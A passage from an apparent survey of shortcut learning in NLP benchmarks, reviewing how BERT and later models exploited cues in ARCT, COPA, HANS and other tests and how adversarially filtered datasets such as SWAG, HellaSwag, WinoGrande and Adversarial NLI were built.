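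A footnote reports that adding the negated items to the training set does produce scores above chance. Niven and Kao attribute this to statistical patterns that link claims with warrants, and promise details in a later paper. They may be right, but the footnote gives no figures, and a model that had learned something about arguments would also score above chance. Habernal and colleagues had tried something similar in 2017, adding the opposite claims to the training set, and their weaker models then did no better than guessing on the original test.

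### Had BERT learned nothing?

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The adversarial test results largely support this for the models they fine-tuned on the original ARCT data. A model that understood even a modest share of the arguments would have changed its answers when the claims changed.

The conclusion goes too far as a statement about BERT in general. On many of the 1,210 training items, a model can lower its training loss by relying on a few words, even if its pretraining gave it knowledge that would help with the intended task. The adversarial set also depends heavily on negation. A model that handles negation badly could not tell a claim from its opposite, and would score near 50% even if it could otherwise follow arguments. Niven and Kao give no human score on the adversarial items to show how hard people find them.

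A near-human score on this dataset was not evidence of an ability to reason about arguments. This weakened the case for treating benchmark scores as a measure of progress, because the scores had also risen with model size. The smaller version of BERT, about a third of the size, had a median of 65.1% on the original test, six points below the larger one. Niven and Kao write that all models performed at random on the adversarial set, though they print figures only for the larger BERT. If so, the larger model did better on the original test because it made better use of cues. They similarly conclude that controlling for such cues becomes more important as models become stronger learners. With only one dataset and two sizes of one model, we cannot tell how often gains from scale come from better use of cues.

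### The Clever Hans comparison

The result quickly attracted attention, and Bender and colleagues later used it in their case against ever larger language models. Benjamin Heinzerling, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN and Tohoku University, discussed it in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to perform simple mental tasks but was responding to cues its handler gave unintentionally. The comparison is apt because in both cases nobody had cheated, and the answers were right as long as the cues were present.

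Heinzerling thought the failure should make researchers sceptical of near-human scores on high-level language tasks. He cited another 2019 finding, that BERT relied on word overlap in NLI, as evidence that ARCT was not an isolated case. He added that nobody was calling large models like BERT useless, and that his own work had shown they were useful.

He also objected to two of Niven and Kao's terms. "Probing" usually means training a small classifier on a network's internal representations to find out what information they contain, which Niven and Kao had not done. "Adversarial" usually describes items that mislead a model into a wrong answer. The makers of an adversarially built benchmark select items because a model gets them wrong. Niven and Kao instead applied the same change to every item, so BERT's low score of 53% cannot be a result of selection.

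Heinzerling mainly proposed testing datasets the way researchers test models, by removing or disturbing one thing at a time. Researchers could withhold part of the input, shuffle the words, assign some labels at random, or replace the nouns and verbs with random ones. If a model's score hardly changed, it was probably not doing the intended task. Until a dataset had passed such checks, researchers would claim only that a model performs well on that dataset, not that it can do the task. BERT's 77% would therefore have been presented from the start only as a score on ARCT.

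He blamed incentives for part of the problem. In his experience, reviewers at the main conferences readily accepted papers with a new top score and tended to reject papers whose contribution was a dataset. He thought more datasets per task would make it harder for a model to succeed by learning the peculiarities of one.

### BERT without the cues: Balanced COPA

Heinzerling also worked on a parallel study later that year, which had a more favourable result for the models. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) examined COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of causal reasoning and one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Each item has a premise and two alternatives, and the system picks the more plausible cause or effect. For example, if a man broke his toe, he more likely dropped a hammer on his foot than got a hole in his sock.

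They used Niven and Kao's measures to look for cues in the 500 training items. The word "a" had the highest coverage, at 21.2%, and a productivity of 57.5%, making it a much weaker cue than "not" in ARCT. They then trained RoBERTa without the premises. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on much more text, averaged 59.6%, where chance is 50%.

They split the test items using the method that Gururangan and colleagues had used for NLI, calling the 190 that this model got right in all three runs easy and the other 310 hard. BERT, fine-tuned on complete items, scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. The best earlier system, which relied on word associations from a large collection of text, had scored 75.3% and 69.0%. Most of BERT's improvement was therefore on items with cues. RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%, beating the earlier system by 16 points even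 on the hard items.

Kavumba and colleagues next removed the cues from the training data. For each training item, they had English speakers write a new premise that made the wrong alternative correct. In one original item, the premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the correct cause is "I bleached the shirt" rather than "I patched the shirt". The new premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is correct. The resulting dataset, Balanced COPA, has 1,000 training items in which every alternative is right once and wrong once. Crowd workers solved 97% of a sample of the new items and all of a sample of the old ones.

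| Model and training set | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT, Balanced COPA | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT lost its advantage on the easy items but kept most of its overall score. It could not have learned to use single words from the balanced training set, so its 74.4% on the hard items must come from something else. The small improvements on hard items are less certain, because the extra training items may explain most of them. When trained on only 500 balanced items, about the size of the original training set, BERT scored 72.8% on the hard items and RoBERTa 85.4%, hardly different from before balancing.

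Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT exploits cues when they are present but can learn the task to some degree when they are not. They also say that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on cues, which slightly overstates the evidence. RoBERTa's scores on easy and hard items differ by 6.3 points when it is trained on the original COPA, and by almost nothing when it is trained on the balanced version. However, the older word-association system shows the same 6.3-point difference even though it never trained on COPA's cues, so some of the easy items may be easier for reasons other than the cues.

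Pretraining had already given BERT some of what COPA requires. Without training BERT on COPA, the researchers used its pretrained next-sentence predictor to choose between the alternatives. The smaller BERT scored 66.4% and the larger 65.0%, and cues in the COPA training set cannot explain those scores.

Kavumba and colleagues offer two explanations of why BERT did so much better on COPA than on the adversarial version of ARCT. COPA may be an easier task, because word associations alone get a system to about 70%, and BERT may be insensitive to negation, on which Niven and Kao's new items depend. The two experiments are also hard to compare. Niven and Kao trained on data with cues and tested without them, while Kavumba and colleagues trained on balanced data and tested on the original test set. The results are compatible, because BERT could do badly when a shortcut it has learned stops working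 and still do fairly well when it is trained without that shortcut.

### Later models on the argument test

In the abstract of the conference paper, Niven and Kao asked researchers to adopt the adversarial dataset as the standard for future work on ARCT. A few months later, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested nine models on both the original and adversarial versions without fine-tuning. For each of the two warrants, they joined the reason, the warrant and the claim into a single text and calculated the average log-probability of its words under the model. The text with the higher average counted as the model's answer.

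| Model | Original ARCT | Adversarial ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| BERT large | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| XLNet large | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa large | 54.3 | 59.9 |

All nine models scored at least slightly higher on the adversarial version than on the original. Without fine-tuning, they had not learned the original dataset's cues, so they had no shortcut for the adversarial version to remove. BERT scored 47.7% on the original without fine-tuning and a median of 71.2% with it, which suggests that most of what the fine-tuned model used came from the 1,210 training items.

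RoBERTa's 59.9% is modest but more informative than BERT's 77%, because on the adversarial version a model cannot reach that score from the warrants alone. RoBERTa large has nearly as many parameters as BERT large, so its eight-point lead probably reflects better training and much more text. This is some evidence that more training text, one ingredient of scaling, produces a real gain. Zhou and colleagues give a human score of 90.9% for both versions, but that figure evidently comes from trained people taking the original test.

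They also altered items from ARCT and two other tests by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing words. They counted a model as consistent if it was right on both versions of an item or wrong on both. For three of the four kinds of change, every model was consistent less than half the time. The models tended to keep the same answer when the right answer had changed, as BERT had done with the negated claims.

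More recent models do far better on the original test. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested several without fine-tuning, using macro F1, an average over the two labels that is usually close to accuracy when the labels are balanced. With four solved examples in the prompt, the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 scored 0.908 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.876, compared with 0.865 and 0.850 with no examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores to 0.549 and 0.673, but Ajjour and colleagues trace many of the errors to answers in the wrong format and to reasoning that hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

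The higher figures roughly match the scores of the trained people in Habernal and colleagues' study, and the models cannot have reached them by learning cues from 1,210 labelled items. Their pretraining data may have included the test, which has been freely available online since 2018. They may also pick the warrant that is true without using the argument. Either would inflate scores on the original items. Testing on the negated claims would expose a model that relied on either alone, but Ajjour and colleagues used only the original version.

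## BERT and word-overlap heuristics in natural language inference, 2019–2020

BERT might have relied on cues in the argument test because it had only 1,210 training items, whereas MultiNLI has 393,000. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models trained on MultiNLI judge entailment by looking for shared words. They gave BERT pairs in which the hypothesis reused the premise's words, and BERT answered "entailment" for more than nine in ten of them, although this was correct for only half. Later studies traced the failure mainly to the training data and found that larger and better pretrained models were much more accurate.

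### Three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues suspected models of following three heuristics, all of which lead to the answer "entailment".

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
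| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

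The words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent in the premise about the senator, but they do not form a clause, because the senator is the one who danced. "The actor slept" is a clause in both constituent examples, and whether it must be true depends on whether "before" or "if" precedes it. Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it, so a model that follows the lexical overlap rule will also answer "entailment" wherever the other two apply.

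All three rules usually give the right answer on the MultiNLI training pairs they apply to. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in which the lexical overlap rule is right and 261 in which it is wrong, an accuracy of 89%. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule, an accuracy of about 95% for each.

Even the 261 exceptions provide little training signal for using word order. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning a second shortcut that treats a dropped negation as a contradiction, while still applying the overlap rule to everything else. McCoy and colleagues expect the same shortage of exceptions in any NLI dataset that crowd workers write in this way.

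### Building the HANS test set

The challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether models have adopted the three heuristics. It has 30 sentence templates, ten for each heuristic, and 1,000 items generated from each template. Each heuristic gives the right answer for five of its ten templates and the wrong answer for the other five. One subsequence template has the premise "The *N*<sub>1</sub> *P* the *N*<sub>2</sub> *V*" and the hypothesis "The *N*<sub>2</sub> *V*", where *N* is a noun, *P* a preposition and *V* a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

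Templates let the researchers rule out other explanations for a model's answers. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, because a model could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without using the premise. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in every grammatical pattern an item requires. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it would be unfair to expect a model to recognize this if its training data only had "believed" followed by a noun. They kept the heuristics separate, so that no lexical overlap item also falls under one of the narrower ones.

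HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because many of its items fall between neutral and contradiction. A model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment. Half the items have each label, so chance accuracy is 50%.

### High scores on one half, low scores on the other

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. Two of them, DAM and ESIM, were also in the 2018 study of easy and hard items. DAM ignores word order, while ESIM processes words in sequence. The third, SPINN, combines words according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The fourth was the smaller version of BERT, with 110 million parameters. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

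| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's scores on the non-entailed items also varied widely between templates. It was right on 39% of the items with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor", and on 0% of those that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer. When the second sentence repeated a clause introduced by a word like "if", BERT correctly labelled it as not entailed about half the time. It almost never did so when the second sentence repeated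 the main clause, as in "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" paired with "The lawyer danced".

BERT scored 97% on the entailed half of the test and 12% on the other half. A guessing model would score about 50% on each, so BERT was applying an incorrect rule. Its average over all 30,000 items, about 55%, hides this because a model that was mostly guessing would score about the same. The average alone would also make DAM, at 50%, indistinguishable from random guessing.

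People make a different pattern of errors. On a sample of HANS, 95 crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. HANS is therefore harder than MultiNLI, on which Nangia and Bowman's workers had scored 92%. The 76% average also excludes another 105 workers who each failed at least one of ten simple control items. However, the workers scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on the others, so they were probably not using the heuristics.

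McCoy and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on NLI tests may come from invalid heuristics rather than a deeper understanding of language. HANS is good evidence that BERT had learned the heuristics, but weaker evidence that they produced its 84% on MultiNLI. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in well under 1% of MultiNLI's training pairs. If such pairs are equally rare in the test set, always answering "entailment" for them can explain hardly any of the score. A looser tendency to answer "entailment" when two sentences share many words could explain more, but HANS measures how BERT extends its training to kinds of sentences it has seldom seen, not this tendency.

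### Architecture or training data?

BERT might fail on HANS because it cannot represent who did what to whom, which would be a limitation of the model. Alternatively, nothing in MultiNLI may have taught it that this matters for inference, which a better dataset could correct.

DAM's architecture is enough to explain its errors, since a model that ignores word order cannot tell a sentence from its reversal. SPINN provides some further evidence that architecture matters. It learned from the same data as DAM and ESIM but was right on 11% of the non-entailed constituent items, compared with 3% for DAM and 1% for ESIM. McCoy and colleagues infer that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that a model with built-in grammatical structure can use it. SPINN's advantage is small, though, and it had help from the parse trees that the researchers supplied for the HANS sentences.

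The evidence suggests that BERT's errors came from its fine-tuning data. Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning on MultiNLI is unlikely to have removed this ability, because MultiNLI is far smaller than BERT's pretraining data. BERT probably still had the information it needed to handle sentences whose subject and object were swapped, but did not use it.

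They tested this by adding 30,000 new items to the training set, about 8% of its original size. The items came from the same 30 templates as HANS, but none were in the HANS test set. BERT then scored 100% on all six groups, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same (84.4%, up from 84.1%). ESIM did as well as BERT on HANS, but DAM still scored only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items.

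To check whether the models had just memorised the templates, the researchers retrained them five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those. BERT scored 100% on held-out subject–object swaps and 84% on held-out non-entailed relative clauses. But when the only passives in the training set were entailed, it scored 0% on non-entailed ones, and vice versa. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, giving every passive sentence the same label.

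In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used much less additional data and no HANS templates. They took hypotheses from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became a premise, paired with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled neutral. If BERT lacked the necessary grammatical information, it would need many examples of each construction. If it had the information but did not use it for the task, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others too.

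Adding 1,215 sentences with subject and object swapped to the training set raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items from 28% to 73%. About 400 were enough for a perfect score on subject–object swaps. Accuracy also rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases, although the added sentences were all simple swaps. Shuffling the words at random did not help. Accuracy on passives remained poor, at 13%, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have learned passives well during pretraining.

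Most of BERT's failure on lexical overlap therefore came from MultiNLI. This is consistent with Kavumba and colleagues' finding that BERT did fairly well on COPA once the cues no longer predicted the answers in its training data. It also limits what a sceptic can conclude from HANS, because a model that starts using word order after a few hundred examples was capable of using it, although a person would not need those examples.

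### A hundred runs of the same training

BERT's 0% accuracy on swapped sentences turned out to be partly due to chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small final layer.

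On MultiNLI's development set, which stands in for the private test set, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93% of the items. Accuracy on subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Across all non-entailed lexical overlap items, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The runs differed much less on the other five groups of HANS items. No run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right.

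Even the best run was only slightly above chance on non-entailed lexical overlap examples, so the original finding holds. But a single run is a poor basis for comparing two models on HANS, and a benchmark score would not help in choosing between runs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen think training can end in many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that chance determines which one a run reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined the same models. According to the summary in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that relied on overlap and those that used syntax lay in separate basins. Gradually changing the weights of one kind of model into those of the other would therefore pass through settings that fit the data worse. The two kinds of run had evidently learned different rules, rather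 than the same rule with different degrees of success.

### Larger and better pretrained models

Two studies found that larger models did better on HANS than smaller ones. If larger models were merely better at exploiting shortcuts, they should have done no better, and perhaps worse. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, whose pretraining used about ten times as much text. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) covered a wider range of sizes and included ALBERT, which saves parameters by using the same weights in several layers. Both studies trained their models on MultiNLI without added examples.

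| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI (Bhargava and colleagues) | HANS (Bhargava and colleagues) | HANS (Tu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tiny | 4 | 67.4 | 50.0 | – |
| BERT medium | 42 | 80.0 | 52.0 | – |
| BERT base | 110 | 84.0 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| BERT large | 340 | 86.5 | 77.8 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 | 90.0 | 82.1 | 77.1 |
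| ALBERT base | 11 | 84.2 | 69.2 | – |

The HANS figures are averages over both labels. Even with a perfect score on the entailed half, RoBERTa large must have got at least 54% of the non-entailed items right to score 77.1%, and at least 64% to score 82.1%. A model can't do that by following the overlap rule. From BERT base to RoBERTa large, HANS scores rose by 13 to 15 points, while MultiNLI scores rose by only about five. On the argument test, by contrast, the larger BERT did better only on the original items.

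Model size alone does not explain the HANS scores. BERT's score barely rose between 4 million and 42 million parameters, while ALBERT base matched BERT base with a tenth of its parameters. RoBERTa base roughly equalled or beat BERT large with about a third of its parameters. The training procedure also mattered. BERT base averaged 54% with one standard training package and 69% with Bhargava and colleagues' own software, and earlier publications had reported scores from 50.0% to 62.5%.

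Part of the difference comes from how long the models train. Tu and colleagues found that BERT base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the training data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. They attribute this to the rare training pairs that contradict the overlap rule. They counted 727 of these pairs, compared with 261 in the HANS paper, perhaps because the two papers matched words differently. BERT took longer to learn these pairs than the rest, so researchers who stopped training when the MultiNLI score levelled off stopped too early.

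To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Scores on HANS fell, and after enough removals most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. They conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from a few counterexamples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data.

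This supports scaling in a limited way. From the same labelled data, the larger and better pretrained models learned something more general than the overlap rule, but they depended on a few hundred helpful examples among 393,000. The gain also did not carry over to every task. When Tu and colleagues trained the same models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", BERT base scored 36.1% and RoBERTa large 39.5%. These sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and the training set contained only 247 non-paraphrase pairs made of the same words, which may have been too few.

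Adding ordinary training data can even worsen a model's performance on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa large on about 25% of the MultiNLI training set, chosen from examples that models found hard, and it did well on both MultiNLI and HANS. Adding another 13% of ordinary examples destroyed its performance on HANS. They could not find such a subset for BERT base.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa still leaned towards "entailment" when unsure. The researchers inserted, deleted or changed characters in words of training examples on which the models had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. The misspellings reduced the exact overlap between the sentences, so a strict overlap rule would have predicted entailment less often. The researchers suggest that the models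 could no longer recognise subtler patterns and relied on the remaining overlap.

### HANS with recent models

Developers of large language models seldom report scores on HANS. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only major release with an NLI score. They tested base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on HANS and four other NLI tests. On HANS, the models did rather badly without solved examples in the prompt and much better with them, and larger models clearly outperformed smaller ones. The researchers found almost no overlap between HANS and the training data of two similar models they had built, so memorisation of test items is unlikely to explain the results.

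Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on HANS without solved examples or fine-tuning on MultiNLI. It scored 82%, above the crowd workers' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%. The older ChatGPT-3.5 had scored 75% in an earlier study. GPT-4o's score means it labeled at least 64% of the non-entailed items correctly.

A high HANS score can also come from the opposite bias, toward answering "non-entailment". When Min, Yang and Wein added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87%, but its score on MultiNLI fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often, even when the sentences meant the same thing. This raises scores on HANS because the sentences in its non-entailed pairs are unusually similar.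 A high HANS score should therefore count as evidence of better inference only if the model also does well on an ordinary NLI test.

The original BERT still relies on word overlap when fine-tuned on MultiNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% accuracy on HANS and 9.5% on its non-entailed lexical overlap items. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised these scores to 63.8% and 54.3%, though the second score varied widely across three runs.

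The same weakness appears when researchers fine-tune much newer models on a small part of MultiNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model was right on 39.2% of the non-entailed HANS items and a Qwen model on 45.1%. Adding plain-language guidance about the task to the training raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, still only about chance. Both models did worse than GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Differences between the models may explain this, but fine-tuning may also have caused it, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues.

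## Tests built to remove cues or to defeat models, 2018–2021

HANS tests for three heuristics, which McCoy and colleagues had to suspect models of using before they could write the items. From 2018 on, several groups tried to build large benchmarks that were free even of cues nobody had yet identified. Some had a program discard items that a trained model could easily get right, some paid people to write items that a model would get wrong, and some made small edits to existing items so that the right answer changed. Models scored much lower on the resulting tests, but the low scores were harder to interpret, since many items had been included because a model had got them wrong.

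### SWAG and HellaSwag: replacing the easy wrong answers

For *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had a program write the wrong answers, which avoided the writing habits of crowd workers. Each of SWAG's 113,000 items gives the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible continuations. One scene begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

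The right ending is the video's actual next caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 endings per scene, and the researchers chose among them by a procedure they named adversarial filtering:

1. Assign a few generated endings to each scene, and split the scenes at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
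3. In the test part, replace generated endings that the classifier recognises with others that fool it.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four simple models of style, which used features such as length, common words and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the items, and the researchers generally kept a scene only if a worker ranked the real ending among the best two of six. On the finished test, where chance is 25%, people scored 88% and the best models scored less than 60%.

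BERT soon reached 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%. When they kept the scenes but shuffled the words of each ending, its score fell by less than ten points. When they removed the scenes and also shuffled the words, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier models had scored on the complete items.

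The cause was the small language model that had written the wrong endings. Its style differed from human writing in ways that BERT could learn but the four simple classifiers missed. The researchers reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, but BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced. When they used OpenAI's GPT to write the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

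HellaSwag uses GPT to write the wrong endings and the larger BERT to filter them. Its 70,000 items come from video captions and the how-to website WikiHow. Filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence WikiHow endings, but only to about 50% with three sentences, because longer texts contain more signs of machine writing. But people also spot nonsense more easily in longer texts, so the researchers settled on two sentences. Crowd workers flagged generated endings that sounded realistic, and the researchers replaced them. This made the items somewhat easier for both people and BERT, but BERT still scored only 47.3%, against 95.6% for people.

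This kind of filtering removes the stylistic cues that the filtering model can detect, but leaves those that only a better model can detect. It also introduces a new cue, because people wrote all the right endings and a machine wrote all the wrong ones. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow items with the smaller BERT in a trial, the larger BERT scored 63%. They accepted that future models might do well on HellaSwag by finding new spurious patterns. They proposed using those models as filters to build another dataset, and calling the task solved only when nobody could make a harder version. That standard is very strict, because even an excellent model makes some mistakes that researchers could collect into a new version.

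"HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" (2019) extrapolated from the scores and training computation of existing models to estimate that, without better algorithms, human-level performance on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years. GPT-3 scored nearly 80% on the benchmark in 2020.

### AFLite and WinoGrande: deleting the easy items

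The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 expert-written pronoun puzzles, mostly in nearly identical pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the pronoun refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", it refers to the suitcase. By 2019, models were scoring about 90% on a version of this test. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues asked in *WinoGrande* (2019) whether the models had acquired common sense or were using cues that the experts had overlooked.

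They had crowd workers write 77,000 such questions in pairs. To stop the workers from repeating themselves, they required each pair to contain a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Three other workers checked every question, and 53,000 passed. The researchers then deleted the easy ones with an algorithm known as AFLite, for lightweight adversarial filtering:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set these aside. Use the resulting model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question.
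2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. Give every question a score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct for it.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that the scores are at least 0.75.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75, or fewer than 10,000 remain.

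Typically, about 50 classifiers would not have trained on a given question. If 40 of those predicted its answer correctly, its score would be 0.8, and AFLite could delete it. The idea is that a linear classifier is too simple to reason about trophies and suitcases, so if it can predict the answer from the embedding, the question probably contains a cue.

AFLite left 12,282 questions. In one that it deleted, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks "because he found them exciting", and the question is which toys he found exciting. Both the monkey's attitude to the balls and the word "exciting" are positive, so a program could match them without knowing anything about play. No single word reveals the answer, and filtering by pointwise mutual information, the word statistic that Gururangan and colleagues had used, made little difference to the dataset.

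On the filtered test, BERT scored 64.9%, RoBERTa 79.1% and people 94.0%. RoBERTa scored 50%, which is chance, when given only the words around the blank that stands for the pronoun.

RoBERTa got its 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including those that AFLite had deleted. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored at chance, but when they used 10,234 questions from the unfiltered training set, it scored 74.7%. RoBERTa therefore learned something from the deleted questions that worked on test items from which AFLite had removed the easy cues. It may have learned to resolve pronouns, or to use subtler cues that linear classifiers cannot use.

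AFLite also weakened the pairs' protection against models that generally favor one option. Each option is right once in an intact pair, so favoring one does not help, but AFLite could delete one question and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. It also says that many of the questions do not meet the original criteria for a Winograd schema. It reports a score of 91.2% for a system named UNICORN but argues that this reflects little progress in commonsense reasoning. Among general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for the largest Llama 2, 83.7% for Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4 with solved examples in the prompt.

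In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) ran AFLite on SNLI using RoBERTa embeddings. The strictest version kept 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs. For comparison, they also trained models on a random sample of the same size.

| | Full SNLI | Random sample | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
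| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The hypothesis-only score fell by more than 23 points to 48.5%, so AFLite removed many of the cues in the hypotheses without anyone having to list them. The score is still well above chance, so some cues remain. The human score fell by ten points, which suggests that the filter also deleted items that were easy for legitimate reasons and kept some with doubtful labels. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility.

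They present the filtered scores as a more accurate estimate of what models can do. But RoBERTa's score depended on which model supplied the embeddings used for filtering: 78.9% with the older ESIM, 71.4% with BERT and 62.6% with RoBERTa itself. There is no obvious reason to regard any of these as its true accuracy on NLI.

The training results are more persuasive. RoBERTa did better on HANS when trained on the third of SNLI left by a less strict AFLite filter than when trained on the whole dataset. Accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 88% to 94% for lexical overlap, from 28% to 46% for subsequences and from 22% to 39% for constituents. Training on a random third of SNLI lowered all three scores. AFLite had evidently removed many examples that encourage the overlap heuristics, although it was given no information about those heuristics.

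### Adversarial NLI: writing against a live model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers try to fool a model. Each worker was given a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis for which that label was correct. The worker immediately saw the model's prediction, with a probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained why the hypothesis might have fooled it, and two other people checked the label, with a third to settle disagreements. Workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis confirmed to have fooled the model.

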